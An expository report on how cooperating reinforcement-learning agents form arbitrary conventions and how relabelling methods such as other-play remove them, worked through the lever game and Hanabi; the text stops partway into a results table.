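# Arbitrary conventions in cooperative games, and removing them by rotating or recolouring what agents see

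## What an arbitrary convention is and how it is detected

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Agents that learn together often settle on arbitrary conventions, which are choices that work only because the partners share them, even though other choices would have worked as well.

Two agents on a square board must meet in a corner without communicating or seeing each other move. They score 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. One pair, trained together, always goes to the top left, and another pair, from a separate training run, always goes to the bottom right. Both pairs score 1 every time. But if we put one agent from each pair on the same board, each goes to its usual corner and they never meet. Neither corner is a better meeting place than the other, and chance early in training decided which one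 each pair uses.

The philosophical notion of a convention comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* (2026) restates it as a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. Coordination problems always have more than one solution, so a group could have settled on a different convention. For example, some groups greet each other by shaking hands, some by bowing and some by kissing on the cheek. Not every regularity is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts eating and sleeping, which everybody does, with driving on the right, which Americans do but might have done on the left. Similarly, meeting in the top left of a board game is a convention, whereas walking around an obstacle is not.

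Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge within the group, which is a demanding condition for a trained neural network. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) apply the core of the definition to agents, treating a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a choice among alternatives.

Partners can share a convention without doing the same thing. In social dancing, the convention assigns one partner to step forward while the other steps back. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a bridge-crossing game in which Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 arrived at incompatible ways of assigning roles. A convention can also fix the meaning of a signal. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of agents that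 use 0 to mean "cat" when others would use it to mean "dog".

Strangers can sometimes coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out, so that each expects the other to choose it. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. That answer stands out because of what people know about the place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points typically rest on labels, which get their meaning from a shared context outside the abstract problem. If the two strangers had only maps with no names, each printed at its own random angle, neither could find Grand Central. Similarly, "top left" can be a focal point only for agents that already agree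 on which side of the board is up.

### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

Researchers usually model these games as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the game has a state, such as the true position and colour of every card. Each agent receives its own observation, which may leave out much of the state, and picks an action. The joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and earns a single reward for the whole team. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action after any history of its own observations and actions. The agents' policies together form a joint policy, whose score is its average total reward, often with later rewards discounted.

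In self-play, an agent plays with its training partner, either during training or in testing. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together. For two runs A and B of a two-player game, the cross-play score is the average score of two pairings, A's first player with B's second and B's first player with A's second, because the first and second players may need to behave differently.

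With more than two runs the scores fill a matrix. Suppose four runs of the corner game settle on the top left, the bottom right, the top left again and the top right:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (top left) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 (bottom right) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (top left) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (top right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, here 1. The mean of the other twelve entries is the cross-play score, here 2/12, or about 0.17. The SP–XP gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, here about 0.83. With many runs spread evenly over the corners, the cross-play score would approach 1/4 and the gap 3/4. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, interpret a large gap as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from training.

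Measured gaps can be about as large. In Yōkai, a card game about grouping face-down cards by colour, agents with ordinary training averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026, *The Yōkai Learning Environment*).

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing training methods whose independently trained agents work together at first meeting. It aims to close this gap without making the agents play badly. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several AI designers should all adopt if they cannot coordinate in advance on particular games. Their example is self-driving cars from different firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the test. Each designer trains a full team with the agreed method and keeps only one member.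 The members from different designers then play a single episode together, with no time to study their partners. Ordinary self-play can fail this test. For example, if robots learn to avoid collisions by swerving, each training run picks left or right at random, and robots from different runs crash half the time.

A small gap does not by itself show that agents play well. Agents that choose a corner at random score 1/4 with either their training partner or a stranger, so their gap is zero even though they are bad at the game. The gap has to be read alongside the self-play score, so Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of their program and discarded the 11 that fell below a minimum score in self-play.

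They worried instead that nearly all published cross-play scores come from one program run several times with different random seeds, whereas independent designers would each write their own program. So they varied details of the code, such as the learning-rate schedule and how the network's weights are initialised, and trained eight seeds of each version on Yōkai with other-play, a method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring about the usual test, but it covers only one game and one method, and a single team produced all the versions.

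The gap is also a coarse measure. Fukushima and Puphal note that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game it affected play. They looked for conventions directly in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. For each card played, they computed the exact probability that the play would fail, given the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compared this prediction with the actual failure rate. Agents whose training left them only the literal content of hints failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted. Agents at the fifth and last level of the same series, which had the most room for interpretation, failed 21.68 points less often than predicted, and human players from an online community that teaches its conventions failed 26.16 points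 less often.

Blocking the agents from making plays in one situation that relied heavily on convention lowered the score barely more than random blocking did, because the agents made some of the blocked plays in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when each was blocked separately. Conventions, at least in Hanabi, seem to compensate for one another. The measure is limited, however, because a partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces a positive margin, and that practice is not very arbitrary.

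### Symmetries, orbits and equivariant policies

The corners of the board cause trouble because nothing in the game tells them apart. The notion of a symmetry makes this exact. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. In the definition of Hu and colleagues, a relabelling φ matches each state, observation and action one-to-one with another of its type (or with itself), and it must satisfy three conditions for every state s, next state s′, action a, observation o and agent i:

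- Transitions: P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)
- Rewards: R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)
- Observations: O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that φ preserve the probabilities of the starting states.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with a goal in the middle. Suppose the goal is at height 0 and the robot is directly below it, at height −1, so that "up" takes it to the goal. Flipping the room top to bottom leaves the goal where it was and puts the robot at height 1. If "up" still means up, it moves the robot to height 2, away from the goal, and the transition condition fails. If the flip also swaps the actions, "up" becomes "down", which again takes the robot to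 the goal. So the flip is a symmetry only if the actions change together with the positions. The same is true of flipping left to right, or of doing both. If the goal were in the top row instead, a top-to-bottom flip would not be a symmetry, because it would move the reward to the bottom row, where the original game gives no reward.

A game's options fall into orbits, which are sets of options that symmetries turn into one another. For example, suppose nine identical face-down cards lie in a 3×3 block, with the places numbered 1 to 9 row by row, and the symmetries are the rotations by quarter turns. A clockwise quarter turn carries place 1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 7 and 7 back to 1, so the four corners form an orbit. It also carries 2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 back to 2, so the four edges form another. Place 5, the centre, doesn't move, so it forms an orbit by itself.

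Suppose two agents must each pick a place at the same moment, and score only if they pick the same one. They can share the rule "take the centre" without any labels, because it picks out one place however each of them views the block. "Take a corner" leaves four candidates, so two agents that choose among them at random match a quarter of the time. To match more often using only corners, they would need a rule that favours some corners over others, and nothing in the game justifies such a rule. A 4×4 block has no safe choice like the centre, because under the same rotations every place shares its orbit with three others.

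An equivariant policy's actions change in step with any relabelling of its observations, so it favours no label. "Take the centre" is equivariant, but "always take the top left" is not, because a quarter turn converts it into "always take the top right", a different policy. On an untouched block, an equivariant policy has to give all four corners the same probability. It can still use position. Muglich and colleagues distinguish equivariant policies from invariant ones, which act the same under every relabelling. In the robot's room, "move towards the goal" is equivariant but not invariant, because flipping the room also flips the correct move.

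Because a policy responds to the whole history of an episode, agents can coordinate during the episode. If one agent moves first and the other can see where it went, the second can follow the rule "go to the corner where your partner is", which is equivariant and succeeds every time. The first agent chose its corner at random, but its choice distinguishes that corner from the others for both agents.

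Playing without labels can lower agents' scores in self-play. Forkel and colleagues give a game in which two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions. Both earn 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third action, both earn 1. Swapping the first two actions is a symmetry, so those two form an orbit and the third forms its own. Self-play finds one of the two ways to earn 2. In a large population of agents trained this way, half the pairings earn 2 and half earn −2, so the average is 0. Agents that always choose the third action earn 1 with any partner, which is one point less than the others earn in self-play and one point more than they average in cross-play.

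"Symmetry breaking" can refer either to forming arbitrary conventions or to preventing them. Muglich and colleagues call it a common failure mode of agents, and Forkel and colleagues define a symmetry-breaking policy as one that is not equivariant. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) also describes conventions that break symmetries, such as "always pick green" in one run and "always pick purple" in another, but it uses "symmetry-breaking approaches" for the methods that stop such conventions from forming.

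In this report, symmetry breaking means agents treating equivalent options differently, as when a pair always heads for the top left. The remedy is a relabelling transform, which gives each agent its own randomly rotated, recoloured or permuted copy of the game to see and act in. Other-play is self-play in which every agent gets an independently drawn transform in each episode.

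## The ten-lever game: why self-play settles on a convention and what relabelling does

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play with a game about levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, once. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

In a simpler version, all ten levers pay 1, so strangers can only choose at random, and they match a tenth of the time. Lowering one payment to 0.9 raises what two strangers can expect to earn from 0.1 to 0.9, because both can now pick out the same lever. Agents trained by ordinary self-play don't learn to choose that lever.

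### How a chance lead becomes a convention

Let pᵢ be the probability that the first player pulls lever i, qᵢ the same probability for the second player, and rᵢ the lever's payment. Both players pull lever i with probability pᵢqᵢ, so their average return is

J = r₁p₁q₁ + r₂p₂q₂ + … + r₁₀p₁₀q₁₀

Gradient ascent, the usual training method, adjusts each probability according to how much J would rise if that probability rose slightly. For pᵢ this gradient is rᵢqᵢ, the lever's reward times the partner's probability of pulling it. A lever is therefore worth pulling only to the extent that the partner already pulls it.

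Suppose the random starting weights leave both players pulling lever 4 with probability 0.12 and each of the others with probability 0.098. For the first player, pulling lever 4 earns 0.12 on average, any other 1-point lever earns 0.098, and the 0.9 lever earns 0.088, so training raises p₄. That increases the second player's gradient on lever 4, so training raises q₄ too, which increases the first player's gradient again. This repeats until both players pull lever 4 every time. With another random seed, a different lever would probably have had the early lead.

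An agent usually keeps a score θᵢ for each lever and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). Forkel and colleagues derive how such scores change under exact gradient ascent. Without the regularisation they study, their formula implies that the score of lever i in this game changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢqᵢ − J). A score rises only if its lever's expected reward, rᵢqᵢ, exceeds the players' current average, J. In the example J is about 0.099, so the score of lever 4 rises and the other nine fall.

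If both players instead start with a probability of exactly 0.1 on every lever, J is again 0.099. Each of the nine 1-point levers earns an expected 0.1, slightly above J, and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. Only the 0.9 lever's score falls, so training begins by making players less likely to choose the one lever that strangers could agree on.

That leaves a nine-way tie, which is unstable. If both players pull each of the nine levers with probability 1/9, their return is 1/9. Now suppose both move a small probability δ from lever 2 to lever 1. The return becomes

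7/81 + (1/9 + δ)² + (1/9 − δ)² = 1/9 + 2δ²

It would have risen by the same amount if both had moved δ from lever 1 to lever 2. The players gain by favouring the same lever, and it doesn't matter which one, so noise in the starting weights or training data determines the choice.

Self-play is equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, so two separate runs settle on the same one a ninth of the time. The expected cross-play score is therefore about 0.11, compared with 1 in self-play. Any particular pair of runs scores either 1 or 0, because their agents match every time or never.

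Hu and colleagues note that a method which maximises the team's own score would never choose the 0.9 lever, but gradient ascent doesn't always find the maximum. If the partner's starting probability on the 0.9 lever is more than a ninth higher than on any other, that lever has the largest gradient, and training can get stuck there because neither player gains by switching alone. Such a run would fall short of the best self-play score, but it would have found the right lever for playing with strangers.

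### The other-play objective

The symmetries of this game are the permutations of the nine 1-point levers that leave the 0.9 lever in place. Muglich and colleagues identify them with the symmetric group S₉, which contains all 362,880 permutations of nine objects. Swapping the 0.9 lever with a 1-point lever isn't a symmetry, because it would change the reward for pulling each of them. So the nine 1-point levers form one orbit and the 0.9 lever forms another by itself.

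A symmetry φ also relabels policies. If the policy π₂ always pulls lever 4, and φ carries lever 4 to lever 7, then φ(π₂) always pulls lever 7. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

with every symmetry equally likely. The first player can still rely on the partner's general approach, but no longer on the partner having settled on the same one of several equivalent levers.

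Hu and colleagues prove that this average equals the return when each player independently uses the uniform mixture of its relabelled policies, meaning that it draws a symmetry at random and plays its policy relabelled by that symmetry. The proof needs two facts:

- Relabelling both policies by the same symmetry leaves the return unchanged, so J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂). Players who pulled the same lever before still pull the same lever, and it pays the same.
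- Following every symmetry in the set by one fixed symmetry gives the whole set again, with each member appearing once. If φ₂ is a uniformly random symmetry, then so is φ₂ followed by φ₁, whatever φ₁ is.

The derivation is then short:

1. Begin with the average of J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) over φ₂, which is the other-play objective.
2. Relabel both policies by a further random symmetry φ₁. The return is the same for every φ₁, so the objective equals the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) over φ₁ and φ₂.
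3. Whatever φ₁ is, φ₂ followed by φ₁ is a uniformly random symmetry. It can therefore be replaced by φ₂ alone, which gives the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).
4. Here φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, so this is the return when each player uses its own uniform mixture.

In the lever game the mixture is easy to work out. Suppose the players pull the 0.9 lever with probabilities a and b. However they divide the rest among the other nine, relabelling spreads it evenly, so each of those levers gets (1 − a)/9 from the first player and (1 − b)/9 from the second. The objective becomes

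J_OP = (1 − a)(1 − b)/9 + 0.9ab

A preference for lever 4 over lever 7 no longer makes any difference. The objective is 0.11 if both players avoid the 0.9 lever, 0.9 if both always pull it, and 0 if only one does. Because the formula is linear in a and in b, no mixed choice can beat the best of these. "Always pull lever 4" scores 1 under self-play and 0.11 under other-play. Muglich and colleagues also arrive at the 0.9 lever, but by allowing only equivariant policies during training. Such a policy must treat the nine levers alike, so its return follows the same formula.

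More generally, an orbit of k levers that each pay r is worth r/k to players who cannot tell its members apart, and other-play selects the orbit with the highest value. In this game, it would choose the odd lever for any payment above 1/9, the value of the other nine. If two of the ten levers paid 0.9, other-play would choose at random between those two and earn 0.45 on average, because the remaining eight would be worth only 1/8.

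*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) has a similar example with colours, in which red has a lower payoff than three interchangeable alternatives but is still the natural choice. Treutlein and colleagues trace the principle behind other-play to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 theory of how to choose among a game's equilibria already required that the choice not depend on arbitrary labels.

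Hu and colleagues tested both objectives over 30 random seeds. The game is small enough that they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from sampled plays. Self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but only about 0.1 with self-play agents from other runs. Other-play agents scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with other-play agents from other runs.

The objective alone doesn't guarantee this result, because it has a second, lower peak where both players avoid the 0.9 lever. The 0.9 lever is the better choice only when the partner pulls it with probability above 10/91, or about 0.11. With exactly even probabilities, the partner pulls it with probability 0.1, so plain gradient ascent from there would begin by moving away from it, as in self-play, and would end at an expected payoff of 0.11. The agents in the experiment reached the higher peak,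 but in a larger game it may be harder to tell whether a poor result comes from the objective or from the search.

### Giving each agent its own copy of the game

Computing the average over all symmetries is impractical in most games, so Hu and colleagues estimate it by sampling. At the start of each training episode, the program independently draws a random symmetry for each agent and keeps it until the episode ends. It uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes, lets the agent choose an action in its own labels, and translates the action back into the labels of the real game. The real game and the learning algorithm don't change, so the method can be added to any form of self-play training.

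Suppose in one episode label 4 stands for real lever 7 in the first agent's copy and real lever 2 in the second agent's. The 0.9 lever is number 10 in every copy.

| Rule that both agents follow | Relabelling | First agent pulls | Second agent pulls | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull lever 4 | Separate | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Pull lever 4 | Shared | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Pull lever 10 | Separate | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |

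The second row shows why both agents can't have the same transform. If the label 4 stands for lever 7 in both copies, agents that follow "pull lever 4" still match every time, and training rewards the convention as much as before. In the proof's notation, J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂), so the objective is the same as in self-play.

Applying the same transform to every agent would be a form of domain randomisation, the common practice of varying irrelevant features of the training environment. For example, varying the camera angle teaches an object detector to recognise things from any side. Other-play needs an asymmetric form, in which the agents see different versions of the same episode, so they learn to cope with a partner who has broken the symmetry differently.

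With two agents, relabelling one of them would be enough, as the objective does, because only the difference between their labels matters. With more agents, each usually gets its own random relabelling. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) does this in a simulation of how opinions spread, where some agents earn a reward for conforming. Without relabelling, these agents could maximise that reward by all making the same initial guess, before observing any signal from their neighbours. Real people couldn't do this, so a model that allowed it would be unrealistic.

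The designer has to know the symmetries beforehand, which Forkel and colleagues call the method's big drawback. The method can fail if the designer misses a symmetry or assumes one that doesn't exist. Suppose a designer reshuffles levers 1 to 5 and overlooks that levers 6 to 9 are interchangeable with them. "Always pull lever 6" then still earns 1 in training, as do the same rules for levers 7, 8 and 9. Each run settles on one of these four rules as a convention, so separate runs match a quarter of the time. Now suppose the designer reshuffles all ten levers, for agents that know the levers only by number. The 0.9 lever is shuffled with the rest, so every policy earns 0.099 on average and the agents can't learn which lever to pull.

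### Labels that partners share

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best learning rule that designers could agree on. If one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, and no other stable pair of learning rules earns more. They reason that when actions have no labels, a learning rule must produce every relabelled version of a policy equally often. Each designer's rule therefore amounts to a uniform mixture of those versions, and other-play finds the mixture with the highest return. The argument assumes that the objective has a single maximiser. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail when the players pull levers more than once.

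It also depends on the designers having no shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues formalise this by having each designer train on a separately relabelled copy of the game, then translating the agents' actions back when they meet. Designers who shared a numbering could all adopt the rule "pull the first lever on the list that pays 1" and earn 1 every time. Relabelling puts their lists in different random orders, so under the same rule they would choose the same lever a ninth of the time.

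The disadvantage of giving up labels is clearest when all ten levers give a reward of 1. Relabelling then spreads every policy evenly over the ten levers, so every policy has an other-play value of exactly 0.1 and the objective doesn't favour any of them. Benintendi and colleagues describe other-play as bounded by the symmetries of the environment, and point out that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't by itself determine what agents should coordinate on. But real levers have positions, and often numbers. Two people facing levers numbered 1 to 10 may well both pull number 1 and score ten times as much as other-play agents would on average.

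Hu and colleagues deliberately leave such shared labels out of their problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* offers evidence on how often partners do share labels and read them the same way. It studies language models, which always have labels available because they learn about a game from a written description. In one of its games, two players can use either of two equally good signalling codes to earn 10, or take a safe option worth 8. Methods that ignore labels choose the safe option. Language models asked to write a program for both players almost always coordinated on the same code, by matching letters to numbers in their usual order, and earned close to 10.

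In another of its games, labels made coordination worse. One lever paid 1.01, more than any other, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Players who looked only at the payments would all have chosen the 1.01 lever. But Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, and other models alternated between the two, so programs from different models often failed to match. When instructed to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently chose the 1.01 lever.

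Alphabetical order has a similar weakness. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so two agents that follow the same alphabetical rule in different languages would reverse each other's signals. For a repeated lever game, the same researchers had to number the levers so that the models could refer to them. They gave each player a different random numbering so that the numbers couldn't serve as a focal point.

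So the objection is right that other-play can discard useful information. Whether this lowers the score depends on whether the partner reads the labels the same way, which the game's rules don't specify. Other-play is the cautious choice when the designer has no evidence about that. If there is good evidence that both agents read certain features the same way, relabelling those features loses points.

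### Training against a population of self-play agents

Another way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes such population-based methods from those that aim to avoid conventions. The two approaches lead to different choices in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that an agent trained as the best response to a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine 1-point levers. Its partners are spread over those nine, so pulling any of them scores 1/9 of a point on average. Pulling the 0.9 lever scores nothing, because none of the partners pulls it.

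The expected scores between strangers are as follows:

| | Self-play agent | Best-response agent | Other-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Best-response agent | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Other-play agent | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

An other-play agent does worse than the rest when its partner was trained by self-play. It succeeds only with partners that have also been prepared to meet strangers, which is what zero-shot coordination assumes. An agent that must join whatever team it finds can't assume this, and for it the best response is correct even though it earns only 0.11. The population method also has a problem when the population is small. Among twenty self-play agents, one lever will probably be the most common by chance, and the best response is to pull that one. Another designer's twenty agents may favour a different lever, so the convention now depends on the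 population instead of the pair.

Before developing other-play, Hu and colleagues tried population training. They also tried building a sequence of agents, beginning with one that acts at random and training each new agent as the best response to earlier ones. They wrote that, in hindsight, these approaches would necessarily fail in the lever game. The sequence fails because the 0.9 lever earns slightly less than any other with a random partner, so the first trained agent avoids it and later agents have no reason to return to it.

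Strong entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its probabilities spread out, fails for much the same reason. It does stop a chance lead from growing, by pulling the scores back towards equality. Forkel and colleagues apply it to a game with three levers that pay 3, 3 and 2. With enough regularisation, the agents give the first two levers equal probability and the third a lower one. If they then use only their most probable actions, they choose at random between the first two and earn 1.5 on average, although they could earn 2 by always choosing the third.

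## Hanabi: showing each player different card colours

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which nobody sees their own cards. Agents playing it can develop a code of hints, whereas a convention in the lever game settles one choice.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks. The maximum is 25, though the order of the deck sometimes puts it out of reach. In the two-player game each player holds five cards and on each turn does one of three things:

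- **Play a card.** If it is the next one its colour needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- **Discard a card.** This gives the team back a hint token.
- **Give a hint.** This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that have it.

That makes 20 possible actions: five plays, five discards, five colour hints and five rank hints. A team that loses its third life "bombs out" and, under the standard rules, scores 0 however many cards it has played.

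A hint literally tells a player something like "your first and fourth cards are green". Hint tokens are scarce, so agents benefit from making each hint convey more than that. To find such codes, Hu and colleagues recorded which action followed each hint over 1,000 games. One agent trained by ordinary self-play hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". If the first agent gives this hint to the second, the second keeps a card it should have discarded and may lose a life by playing one it knows little about. The choice of colour is arbitrary, since the third colour could have conveyed either message just as well.

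### One hint under recolouring

Hanabi has 5! = 120 colour symmetries, because reordering the five colours doesn't change the rules, the number of cards or the scores. The ranks are not interchangeable, because the stacks run from 1 to 5 and there are more 1s than 5s. The positions in a player's hand are not interchangeable either, because the cards are kept in the order they arrived.

Other-play gives each agent its own random recolouring for the whole episode. Suppose the receiver's first and fourth cards are green, and the program has drawn these labels:

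| Real colour | Label in the hinter's copy | Label in the receiver's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 |
| Yellow | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 5 | 2 |
| White | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 4 | 3 |

The hinter wants its partner to discard the first card and tries to use the old code:

1. The program recolours everything the hinter observes, including the partner's hand, the stacks and the discard pile. The two green cards appear to the hinter as colour 5.
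2. The hinter chooses the action "hint colour 5".
3. The program translates this action back into the real game, where it becomes "hint green" and points out the first and fourth cards.
4. The program recolours the hint for the receiver, which learns that its first and fourth cards are colour 2. Its rule for colour 5 does not apply.

Label 5 stands for the same real colour in both copies in only a fifth of episodes. In the rest, the receiver decodes a different message or none, so training no longer rewards the code. The receiver still learns from every hint that the two cards share a colour. It can also see which card that colour needs next, because the stacks in its copy are recoloured in the same way as the hint.

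As with the robot in the room, the program has to permute the actions as well as the observations. Otherwise "hint colour 5" would refer to the fifth colour in the game's own list, and could point to different cards from the ones the hinter saw as colour 5.

### The first results

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best-scoring learning method for Hanabi in self-play. They also tested a variant, SAD+AUX, in which the network also predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method, they trained 12 models, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

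| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD+AUX with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Recolouring cut the SP–XP gap of plain SAD from 21.45 points to 8.61 and barely changed its self-play score. The prediction task alone, which involves no recolouring, cut the gap to 6.44. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. Using both methods cut the gap to 1.99, which suggests that they remove partly different conventions.

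With other-play, the three agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with one another. As the networks became more complex, different strategies appeared and the scores fell. Larger networks may have been able to learn more conventions that do not depend on particular colours.

The averages are less certain than the number of pairings suggests. Twelve models give 132 cross-play entries, but each model appears in 22 of them, so one odd model affects many entries. Dropping the worst model raised the score of SAD with other-play by almost three points. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual standard error calculation wrongly treats these entries as independent.

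Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in alternating order, and was told nothing about either. Each deck was used for two games, one with each agent, played by different people. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

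The self-play agent was a reasonably strong baseline, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. But the test was small and used one agent of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of recolouring from other differences between the two. The scoring was also generous, because players kept their points after losing all their lives, on the grounds that this suits a first meeting better. Under the standard rules those games would count as 0, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 for the other-play agent and 3.75 for the self-play agent. The other-play agent would almost certainly still have scored higher, but nearly half its games with people ended with all lives lost.

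### A convention that names no colour

The best agent trained with SAD and other-play mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or followed them with a rank hint to identify the card fully. People could understand this easily, though experienced players don't usually play that way. Its worst partner from the same group used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

This is a residual convention that recolouring does not change. The receiver's rule is π(play fifth | hint c) = 1 for every colour c. A recolouring φ turns it into φ(π)(play fifth | hint φ(c)) = 1 for every c, which is the same rule because φ only permutes the five colours. An agent with this rule therefore does as well with a recoloured partner as with its original one, so the other-play objective does not penalise it.

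Another run could settle on "any colour hint means play your first card". This rule also treats all colours alike, and recolouring can't turn one rule into the other because it doesn't change the cards' positions in the hand. So during training, an agent that uses one rule never meets a partner that uses the other. One rule may be better than the other, since a card's position shows how long the player has held it, but any difference is evidently too small to make every run choose the same one.

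Recolouring also leaves open which type of hint means "play". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report in *Off-Belief Learning* that other-play agents in Hanabi consistently come to use rank hints. They also trained an agent to use colour hints instead, by giving it an extra reward for hinting colours early in training. Other-play agents averaged 21.77 with one another but only 4.05 with this colour-hinting agent. So the high cross-play score depended partly on the runs having settled on the same type of hint.

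Four other methods are meant to make agents treat all colours alike or avoid incompatible conventions. The first builds colour neutrality into the network, the second searches for a wider class of symmetries, and the other two use no relabelling.

### Averaging over colourings

Other-play leaves the agent to learn colour neutrality from examples, and it may learn this imperfectly. Muglich and colleagues guarantee it for a chosen set of recolourings by changing the network. Their method, the equivariant coordinator, recolours the observation in every way the set allows and runs the network on each version. It then reverses each recolouring in the output and averages the results:

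S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ ψ(L_g x), summed over every g in G

Here ψ is the original network, x the observation, G the set of recolourings, L_g the recolouring of the observation and K_g the matching change to the actions.

Suppose a game has only two colours, red and blue, and in some situation the network gives "hint red" a score of 0.9 and "hint blue" 0.1. With the colours swapped, a neutral network would give 0.1 and 0.9, but this one gives 0.7 and 0.3. For the original situation, the method reverses the swap in the second pair of scores, giving 0.3 for red and 0.7 for blue, and averages them with the original scores to get 0.6 for red and 0.4 for blue. The same calculation for the swapped situation gives 0.4 for red and 0.6 for blue, so swapping the colours now swaps the scores.

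The guarantee holds only if applying any two recolourings in the set, one after the other, gives a recolouring that is also in the set. Recolouring the input then only reorders the terms in the sum. The method also averages the network's memory of earlier turns over the recolourings.

Averaging over all 120 colourings takes too much time and memory, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of 5 and 10. With the colours arranged in a circle, the set of 5 contains the rotations, and the set of 10 adds their mirror images. The rotations stop a network from favouring one colour outright, but they still permit a rule such as "hint the next colour round the circle from the last one hinted", because rotating the colours also rotates the colour to hint. Adding mirror images excludes that rule by turning "next" into "previous", but still permits "hint either neighbour of the last colour". Only a larger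 set would exclude every rule of this kind.

The method can be applied to agents that have already been trained, without training them further. Muglich and colleagues did this with four kinds of agent, including some trained by independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its actions as if its partner were part of the environment.

| Training method | Cross-play before | With 5 colourings | With 10 colourings | Games bombed out, before and with 10 |
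|---|---|---|---|---|
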